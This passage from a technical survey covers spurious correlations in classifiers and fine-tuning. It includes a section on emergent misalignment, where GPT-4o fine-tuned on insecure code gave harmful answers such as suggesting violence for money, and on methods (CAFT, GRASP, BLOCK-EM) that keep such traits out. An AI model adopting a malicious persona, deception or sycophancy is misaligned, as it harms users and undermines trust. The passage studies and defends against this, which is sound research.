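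| Without group labels | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |

The rows come from different papers, so other differences in training may explain part of the gaps of 14 and 31 points. Still, Just Train Twice scored 86.7% and 81.1% on the same two datasets with settings chosen on group-labelled validation data. That is no better than the top row on Waterbirds and only 3 points better on CelebA, so some of its lead over the bottom row might come from model selection rather than the training method.

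Yang and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by trying 16 random configurations of each and using no group labels for training or selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Learning from failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
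| Sampling the labels equally | 70.0% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Retraining only the classifier on balanced labels | 76.3% | 69.6% | 66.1% |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice scores 33 points below its published result and does worse than standard training. Balancing the labels works much better. The implementations differ, so model selection may not explain the whole drop, but a developer without group labels should expect results closer to these than to the published ones.

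Researchers still commonly select models with group labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) used worst-group validation accuracy both to tune its method and to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) applied the same rule to every method it compared, including those designed to work without group labels. It states that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". Using one rule makes the comparison fair, but people without group labels cannot use that rule to obtain the reported scores.

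### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the label where the model does worst:

$$\min_{y}\; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid \text{label } y\right]$$

Yang and colleagues selected the models in their benchmark this way. Averaged across methods, worst-group accuracy was less than 2 points lower than when they used group-labelled validation data for selection. They also compared several rules for deciding when to stop training. The next table shows how many points lower worst-group accuracy was under each rule than at the best possible stopping point.

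| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Mean of the class accuracies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is a much better rule for choosing a model than overall accuracy, and it needs no group labels. But its largest improvements were on CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments and MIMICNotes, the four datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having imbalanced labels. On MetaShift, where they list only a spurious correlation, the improvement was 0.4 points. The rule may therefore work mainly by rejecting models that are inaccurate on the rarer label.

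Choosing a model by its accuracy on each label can fail badly when the labels are balanced. Suppose that half of the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and that the background matches the bird in 95% of each. A model that follows the background is 95% accurate on both labels, although it misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background. A model that is 90% accurate for all four combinations of bird and background is only 90% accurate on both labels, so this rule selects the model that follows the background.

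The rule can also fail when labels are imbalanced. Women make up about 94% of the blond people in CelebA. If one model is right about 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, and another is right about 85% and 75%, their accuracies on blond people are 87.1% and 84.4%. If both models are more accurate on people who aren't blond, the rule chooses the first model, even though it is 35 points worse on blond men.

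Selecting for accuracy on the worst class or group can also favour models with lower precision, which accuracy by group doesn't measure. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A model that predicts "blond" more often will correctly label more blond men, but it will also mislabel more people who aren't blond. In a medical test, this could mean more false alarms.

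### Using a biased model's predictions as groups

Tsirigotis and colleagues use a deliberately biased model $h$ to divide the validation data. For each label $y$ and each possible prediction $b$, let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation examples with label $y$ for which $h$ predicts $b$. With $K$ classes, the score of a candidate model $f$ is

$$\widehat{\text{BalAcc}}(f; h) = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,\,b} \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|} \sum_{i \in S_{y,b}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

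This is the unweighted mean of the cell accuracies. If $h$ predicts the bird from the background alone, the waterbirds it classifies as landbirds are exactly the waterbirds on land. The four cells then match the four true groups, and the score estimates accuracy on the ideal reference distribution. Tsirigotis and colleagues also use a version that takes the lowest cell accuracy instead of the mean, which they found more suitable for tasks with few classes.

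The quality of the score depends on how $h$ is trained. The test used corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which the type of distortion matched the label for 99% of the training images. Training the network's features without labels and fitting only a linear classifier on top gave a correlation of 0.82 between the score and true group-balanced test accuracy. Training the whole network on the labels gave a correlation of 0.69.

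The proposed explanation is that a fully supervised network may fit the entire training set. Its predictions then mostly agree with the labels in every group, and the score becomes little more than ordinary accuracy. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77).

The full method also uses $h$ to train the final model. During training, it adds a term to the model's score for each label, equal to the logarithm of that label's frequency among examples with the same biased prediction. Because this term already accounts for the spurious feature, learning that feature does less to reduce the training loss. Without any group labels, the method reached 86.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 86.5% on the worst group of CelebA. As with evidential alignment, the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds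 validation set help the Waterbirds result.

The score misleads when $h$ follows the core feature. In the digit example from *ZIN*, colour matches the label for 85% of the pictures and shape for 75%. Suppose $h$ follows colour, the stronger predictor. A candidate that also follows colour is right in every cell where $h$ is right and wrong in every other cell, so it scores 50%. A candidate that follows shape scores 75%, because shape matches the label equally often in each cell. The score therefore favours shape, which is correct under process A and wrong under process B. Any score that depends only on inputs and labels favours the same feature under both processes, because they generate the same inputs and labels, so it must be wrong under one of them.

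Unlabelled data from the place where the model will be used can supply some of the missing information. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, group such inputs into clusters and use the most confident model for each cluster. To tune a method, they take the candidate that this procedure picks most often. They first adjust each model so that its confidence matches its accuracy on the original data, but this doesn't make the confidence reliable in each group. A model that relies on the background could be about 95% confident that a waterbird on land is a landbird, and so be chosen for that cluster.

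### Recent results without group labels

In 2026, Garg and colleagues reported the most direct test of such a substitute. They group the validation images by which of NCT's easy and hard branches the model predicts. They then use the lowest branch accuracy to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The table compares this score with true worst-group accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the model's successive versions during training in the same order.

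| Dataset | Rank correlation | Substitute score on validation data | True worst-group accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.71 | – | – |
| Digits with few 8s | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The percentages are for the model after it has split each class once. On three of the datasets, the score is a good guide to which version of the model to keep. Garg and colleagues say the correlation is low for the last dataset because standard training already reaches 93.9% on the worst group, so the first model's errors don't separate the 8s well. The low correlation did little harm there because there was little room for improvement.

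The score is much less useful as an estimate of worst-group accuracy. It was 16 points too low on CelebA and 7 points too high on the coloured digits. One likely reason is that each branch belongs to a single class, so all its images have the same predicted label and its accuracy is a form of precision rather than the accuracy on a group. The correlations also come from following one method through training, so they don't show that the score can be used to choose between different methods.

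*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large pretrained models for data in tables. It tunes the group-based methods it compares against by worst-group validation accuracy, using true groups where they exist and estimated groups elsewhere. For one setting of its own method, worst-group accuracy on the Adult dataset varied only from 70.37% to 70.44% across the values tested. Group labels were therefore less necessary for tuning that setting, and the same value was used for all datasets.

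Small validation sets are a problem even when the true groups are known. If the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images had the same group proportions as the training set, only about 14 of them would show a waterbird on land, and one more mistake would lower the accuracy on that group by 7 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* kept the strong spurious correlation in its validation data and found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable. It points out that earlier evaluations often had plenty of such examples.

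*ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning for several known groups at once, compared tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by overall loss. Tuning by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group when there were 26,000 training examples. With 260, it was unreliable and sometimes left the worst group with a higher loss than tuning by overall loss did.

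## What changes when the hidden correlation enters or is corrected during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can correct a hidden correlation or introduce a new one. Correction often takes little training, because a model that already represents the core feature may need only a new final layer. But that layer has to be fitted on data that are better balanced than the training data. When the correlation enters during fine-tuning, developers can compare the model before and after to see what it learned, but they can't tell from the comparison which part of it is unwanted.

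### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a classifier takes the features $z$ that the rest of the network has computed and adds them up, with a weight for each. In the standard Waterbirds model, the main fault was the weight on the background. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method by Kirichenko and colleagues, changes only these weights:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
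2. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on the balanced data:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_i \ell(y_i,\, w \cdot z_i + b) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Because the balanced samples are small, the method repeats the last two steps ten times and averages the weights. On four standard benchmarks, its worst-group accuracy was at most 3 points below group DRO's, which requires a group label for every training example.

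The balance of the held-out data matters more than refitting the last layer. An earlier study had found that refitting helped even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data, which would have helped developers without group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by removing examples until the minority groups were between 5% and 100% as large as the majority groups. They varied the training and held-out data separately and kept the amount of data constant. Refitting gave a clear gain only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data.

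Developers who have only class labels can balance the classes, but doing so while fine-tuning the whole network can reduce worst-group accuracy. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training when examples of the rarer label were repeated or given more weight. Zhang attributes this to the network overfitting the few minority examples within the rarer class. Discarding examples of the common label was more stable on those datasets but slightly worse on Waterbirds, where it removes some of the scarce images of landbirds on water. Hill and colleagues found that refitting only the last layer on label-balanced data avoids the collapse and can repair a network that has already collapsed.

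### Replacing the group labels with errors

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Qiu and colleagues, uses the first model's errors to balance the held-out data. It trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%, where example $i$ has the weight

$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first model assigns to the right label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is larger for rarer labels, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply an example's weight rises as $\hat p_i$ falls. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p_i = 0.05$ gets 52 times the weight of one with the same label and $\hat p_i = 0.95$. On Waterbirds, this setting raised the two minority groups' share of the total weight from about 5% to 46%. A second penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

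Just Train Twice has to stop training its first model early, before it memorises the minority examples. AFR avoids this problem by using held-out images, on which even a fully trained network still makes mistakes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
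| CivilComments | 55.6% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays from two collections | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

In the X-ray task, the spurious feature is the collection the image came from. The gain on this task came with a drop in average accuracy, from 95.3% to 70.1% with AFR and to 64.2% with DFR.

AFR still needs some group-labelled validation data, though not much, to choose $\gamma$ and the strength of the penalty and to decide when to stop. On Waterbirds, every value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 30 beat standard training, and five labelled images were enough for nearly the full gain. But the five-image result relies on the validation set's balanced backgrounds. Five random images from the training distribution would contain no waterbird on land about 94% of the time.

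CelebA shows a limit that better tuning can't remove. As with Just Train Twice, most of the extra weight on blond people goes to women. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the labels, but it couldn't balance the groups. The same refitting reached 86% with weights based on the true groups.

### When the features themselves are at fault

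Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network didn't learn. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had an easily recognised digit in the top half and a car or truck, the core feature, in the bottom half. A new last layer could still tell cars from trucks when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them, because the network had then lost too much information about the vehicles.

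Noise in the core feature can have a similar effect. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) found that standard training learns core features well only if they predict the label better than the spurious features do. The digits from process A fail this condition because their shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and their colour only 15%. In other cases, the network computes the core feature but drops it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier on selected features from all layers and reports significant gains on several benchmarks.

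A single feature can also encode both core and spurious information. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to the ISIC skin images. None of the malignant images had a coloured patch, so they created the missing group by pasting patches into some of those images.

| Group | Standard training | DFR |
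|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

They report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the refitting. Afterwards, a different group had the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%. The new layer did not use 96% of the features, but some of those it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only reweight such a feature as a whole, so it cannot separate the two responses.

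The refitted model was also much more accurate on images with patches, whatever the diagnosis. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since pasted patches appeared only on malignant lesions in the balanced data. If so, creating the missing group by hand introduced a new spurious feature.

Even with good features, the fitting procedure can favour the wrong one. The usual penalty on large weights makes it cheap to rely on features that vary a lot, because a small weight on them has a large effect. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the penalty as

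$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features in direction $k$ and $v_k$ is how much the classifier relies on that direction. If the spurious feature has five times the spread of the core feature, its variance is 25 times as large, and relying on it costs a twenty-fifth as much. Whitening rescales the features and removes the correlations between them, so that every $\lambda_k$ is 1.

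Whitening needs no group labels, and it improved robustness on standard benchmarks. In one of the paper's simulations, the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the core feature predicted the label almost perfectly. The paper's formula for the whitened classifier gives the core feature a weight of 0.97 and the spurious feature 0.02, once both are on the same scale. Removing the preference for high-variance features was enough there because the core feature was the better predictor. Whitening doesn't protect against reliance on the spurious feature when that feature predicts the label better, and it could do harm when the core feature is the one with high variance.

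### A trait that enters with the task

Language models raise the opposite problem, since fine-tuning may introduce a hidden correlation that the model didn't have before. Developers usually fine-tune them on examples that a person or another model selected or wrote for one task. The examples may also share a trait that the developer didn't intend to teach, such as a tone or a political slant.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. When they kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, the effect didn't appear.

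Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a spurious correlation. The task is writing insecure code, and the trait is the persona of someone who hides malicious intent. They write the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over personas $p$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

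Fine-tuning on examples that all have the malicious persona raises $P(p \mid x)$ for that persona on every prompt, including prompts about other subjects.

Unlike CelebA, which includes some blond men, the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples for reweighting to emphasise. If all the insecure code comes with the malicious persona, reweighting cannot separate the two. However, the developer also has the original model and can check how it answered before fine-tuning introduced the trait.

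Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list alternatives to this explanation that emphasise the intent implied by the data or properties of the training process, and they note that each rests on different models and datasets. The effect is also less regular than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and counted misalignment only where the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

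When misalignment occurred, it came late. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping early is a simple remedy. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that both misalignment and recovery from it depend heavily on superficial properties of the data. An apparently rapid recovery mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length.

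### Removing a direction or blocking it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. If $h$ is the vector of activity at some layer and $u$ is a unit vector for the unwanted concept, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The model then can't use the concept at that layer while it learns the task. Schreiber and Goldstein say CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models, but they note that a person has to interpret each new model's features to choose the directions.

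Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that this also removes the original model's legitimate uses of the concept. For example, a model may need to represent malicious intent to recognise an attack. Their method, GRASP, instead tries to stop fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the concept, and it finds the direction without labels.

GRASP works on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices fixed and learns a low-rank change $\Delta W$ to each. Any matrix can be written as a sum of parts $\sigma_j u_j v_j^\top$, where $v_j$ is an input pattern, $u_j$ is the output pattern it produces, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the connection between them. GRASP fine-tunes the model once normally and takes the strongest part, $u_1 v_1^\top$, of each $\Delta W$. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, blocking learning along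 those directions.

This finds the unwanted trait only if the trait dominates the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient for each training example $i$, meaning the change it asks for, into a trait part $g_i^S$ and a task part $g_i^T$. They make three assumptions:

1. The trait is coherent. Every example pushes the model in the same direction and only the strength varies, so $g_i^S = \alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$ with $\alpha_i > 0$ and average strength $\bar\alpha_S$.
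2. The task is complex. Its average gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, as insecure code ranges over many kinds of flaw. Single examples vary around that average by a limited amount, $\tau$.
3. The trait is surprising. The original model didn't expect it to accompany the task, so it produces much larger gradients: $\bar\alpha_S \gg \lVert \mu_T \rVert_F$ and $\bar\alpha_S \gg \tau/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

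Under these assumptions, the directions that GRASP finds are close to the true ones:

$$|u_1^\top u_S| \cdot |v_1^\top v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\kappa}{\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha_S}\right)$$

Here $\kappa = \lVert \mu_T \rVert_F / \bar\alpha_S$ is the strength of the task's average gradient relative to the trait's. The left side is 1 for a perfect match. If the trait's gradient is five times as strong as the task's, and the task is spread over 25 directions, the middle term is 0.08, so the match is at least 0.92 given enough data. If the two are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the middle term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. More data shrinks the last term but doesn't change the middle one.

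During the second round of training, GRASP changes each gradient $g$ before the model learns from it:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The new gradient has no component along $u_1 v_1^\top$, so the original model's use of that connection does not change. The optimiser that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used rescales gradients afterwards, which could reintroduce some of the trait, but they found little leakage. The blocked direction's average share of the update's overall size fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

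### How well GRASP worked

In the first test, they fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on the insecure code and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. The task score, the share of code completions with a security flaw, was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

| Method | Labels used to find the direction? | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
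|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about 2 epochs | – | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | Yes | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Blocking a labelled direction, 2 epochs | Yes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

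The fall from 59.1% to 0.0% is smaller than it looks, because most of the 59.1% came from incoherent answers. Excluding those answers, the fall is from 4.0% to 0.0%. GRASP also needed a third epoch to reach a task score of 92.3%. It kept about 86% of ordinary fine-tuning's gain in that score after two epochs and about 97% after three.

It did hold up better under longer training than the labelled direction, where misalignment rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar rise. Its method discourages changes that strengthen a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned after enough training.

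A score of zero on the eight questions is weak evidence that nothing else has changed, because the test is narrow. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original researchers chose the questions after seeing which answers were interesting, and misalignment was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy, and found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours they show.

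The second test used 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRASP reduced misalignment on the general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% (roughly 20 answers to 4). The task was to give the same kind of bad advice on medical questions, and GRASP scored 2.28 out of 5, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the direction from the model's activity during training left more misalignment (1.3%) but gave a higher task score (2.85).

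For the third test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues built a dataset of 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned right politically and 30% were neutral. They asked the model about subjects such as immigration and gun control. A judge model scored each answer 1 if it leaned right, 0 if left, and 0.5 if neutral or mixed.

| Model | Political score | Change | Quality of financial advice (0–5) |
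|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | – | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Direction removed when answering | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the drift by more than half. The model trained with it also gave better financial advice than the one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but both gave much worse advice than the original model. A developer who wanted good financial advice would have done better not to fine-tune on these posts, so the test is informative about drift but not about whether GRASP preserves a useful skill.

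### Does GRASP work without supervision?

GRASP finds its direction without labels, an advance over methods that require naming the concept first. But the evidence that it finds the right direction came from tests for traits the researchers already knew about. They measured misalignment after training on data known to cause it, and political slant after selecting posts for their slant. Someone who didn't suspect a political slant would have had no reason to ask the model about gun control. Early stopping has the same weakness, because it requires measuring the unwanted behaviour at each checkpoint.

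Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets where they expected their assumptions to hold. In the medical and financial models, the largest singular value averaged 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, respectively, which is consistent with a single dominant trait. But the first direction could instead reflect something harmless that the examples share, such as their format or length. Running the same analysis on secure code, or on the educational version of the insecure code, would show whether the gap is specific to unwanted traits.

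A larger difficulty is that a surprising trait isn't necessarily unwanted. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same model on the same customer-service conversations, all written in a very formal style. One company wants the style, but the other wants only the product knowledge. The data and the update are identical, so GRASP would block the same direction for both. Lin and colleagues proved that this problem exists for inputs and labels, and having the original model doesn't remove it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues in effect concede this when they recommend inspecting the directions and using subject knowledge to decide whether to remove them.

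In other settings, the shortcut lies outside the strongest direction. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned all the weights of three language models on four classification tasks, including CivilComments. They then deleted all but the strongest parts of each update, the reverse of what GRASP does. This reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. Deleting the strongest parts instead destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap.

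The two results are compatible, because Sun and Troitskii didn't find the same pattern in LoRA updates. Their tasks also had shortcuts that worked only some of the time, whereas the malicious persona was present throughout the insecure-code dataset. But the results mean a developer can't assume which end of the update holds the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii call their method label-free, yet they chose how much of each update to keep by measuring the gap between groups on balanced validation data, which requires group labels.

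## What if some combinations never appear in the training data?

If a combination of label and spurious feature never appears in the training data, reweighting can't help, because there are no examples to upweight. Accurate group labels don't help either, nor does a larger sample with the same gap. The missing information has to come from outside the labelled training set. It can come from a few constructed examples, unlabelled data where the combination occurs, or a person who judges which of the model's features matter.

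### Why the weight would have to be infinite

Reweighting imitates the ideal reference distribution by giving each example in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{p_{\text{ideal}}(g)}{p_{\text{train}}(g)}$$

Under reweighting, each blond man in CelebA has to count about 29 times. If the dataset had only ten blond men, each would have to count about 4,000 times, and the model would learn what blond men look like from ten photographs. If it had none, the weighting formula would divide by zero. Tsirigotis and colleagues point out that many robustness methods rebalance or reweight the data and therefore assume that every group occurs in training.

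The methods that adjust weights during training have the same problem. Group DRO can't raise the weight of an empty group because there is no loss to compute for it. If the first model in Just Train Twice follows the spurious feature, it gets every training example right, so there are no errors to upweight.

### Two rules that agree on all the data

Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model detects cows and another detects grass.

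| Photograph | In the data? | Cow detector's answer | Grass detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

Both models are 100% accurate on the training data. Validation data from the same collection have the same gap, so any score computed from the models' answers there is the same for both. Recording the background adds nothing because it only repeats the label. Recording the environments separated shape from colour in the digit example, but it does not help here if cows stand on grass and camels on sand in every country, because both features are then perfectly stable across countries.

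The rule a network learns then depends on which is easier to learn. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set. A network trained in the standard way reached only 7.0% accuracy on the worst group, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had mostly learned the background.

Having only a few minority examples is not much better for model selection. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the validation data had two minority examples, which a model could classify correctly by chance. If 20 candidate models each do no better than a coin toss on the minority, each has a 25% chance of getting both examples right. The chance that at least one does is 99.7% if their errors are independent. In one of the study's comparisons, the settings with the best validation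 score reached an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test data. Changing a single component would have given 81.1%.

### Which features the training data support

Zhou and colleagues describe the problem more generally with minimal sufficient statistics. A summary $T(X)$ of the input is sufficient if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the summary is known:

$$p(y \mid T(x), x) = p(y \mid T(x))$$

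A sufficient summary is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient summary, so it contains nothing superfluous. Zhou and colleagues treat the minimal sufficient summary under the ideal reference distribution, $T_{\text{ideal}}$, as the core features. They then compare it with $T_{\text{train}}$, the minimal sufficient summary under the training distribution.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that only the input distribution shifts. Some inputs are more or less common in training than in the ideal distribution, but any given input has the same label probabilities in both. Then

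$$H_{\text{train}}\big(T_{\text{train}}(X) \mid T_{\text{ideal}}(X)\big) = 0$$

The core features of a training input determine its learned features. This is because the label probabilities don't change, so the core features are also sufficient on the training data, and a minimal summary can be computed from any sufficient one.

A corollary shows that if every possible input occurs in training, however rarely, the learned features are also minimal and sufficient under the ideal distribution, so they are the right features to learn.

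When some inputs are missing from the training data, the theorem holds only for the rest. In the cow example, the animal determines the background in every training photograph, so the entropy of "grass" given the animal is zero, and a grass detector satisfies the theorem. In the ideal distribution, half of the cows stand on sand, and the same entropy is 1 bit. The learned features can therefore include a spurious feature or omit a core one.

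Zhou and colleagues produced both failures with a small network and an artificial task. Each input is a string of three to six blocks of letters, with a number from 1 to 10 before and after each block. If the number after a block is larger than the number before it, the block adds the difference to a total, and otherwise it adds nothing. The label is the last digit of the total.

| Gap in the training data | Accuracy on strings like the training data | Accuracy on the missing kind |
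|---|---|---|
| The last block always has the larger number after it | 99.9% | 14.7% |
| One block always has a special run of letters, and its difference alone gives the label | 100.0% | 10.3% |

In the first row, the network had learned the rule for the other blocks but didn't apply all of it to the last one. In the second, it used the special letters as a shortcut, and without them its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

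The corollary describes an ideal learner with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that standard training will work in practice. CelebA contains blond men, and standard training still fails on them. The corollary also doesn't apply to the digits from *ZIN*, even though all four combinations of shape and colour occur there. The theorem assumes that the label probabilities for a given input are the same in the training data and the ideal distribution. Under process A, when shape and colour agree, the label matches them 94% of the time in the training data but only 75% of the time in the ideal distribution.

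### New combinations of shape and colour

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested missing combinations with photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The objects come in six shapes and six colours, and the task is to name the shape. Each shape appears in training with only two to five of the colours, but every shape and every colour is equally common overall. The test set covers all 36 combinations equally.

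| Colours seen per shape | Familiar combinations | Standard training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Tsirigotis and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of the three older methods is close to the share of familiar combinations, as it would be if they got nearly all of those right and nearly all of the others wrong. With two colours per shape, this is worse than guessing among the six shapes on unfamiliar combinations, which would bring overall accuracy to about 44%. This is probably because each colour also occurs with only two shapes. A model that has seen red only on cubes and cones can reach perfect training accuracy by answering "cube" or "cone" for anything red, which is always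 wrong for a new combination. Group DRO had the colour labels for both training and validation, but they made no difference.

If the new method got every familiar combination right, its 59.6% accuracy would imply about 39% accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. That is well above guessing, but the method would still misclassify most examples with unfamiliar combinations.

The method has two parts, and their contributions are very different. One part is the logarithmic term that it adds to each label's score during training. With the true colour $z$ of each image, the adjusted model is

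$$p_\theta(y \mid x, z) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \log \hat p(y \mid z)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's score for shape $y$. For a combination that never occurs, the added term is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. If there are no red spheres, the sphere score drops out of the loss for red objects, so training doesn't teach the network that a red object can't be a sphere. This avoids the infinite weight, but without colour labels the method has to replace the colour with a biased model's prediction.

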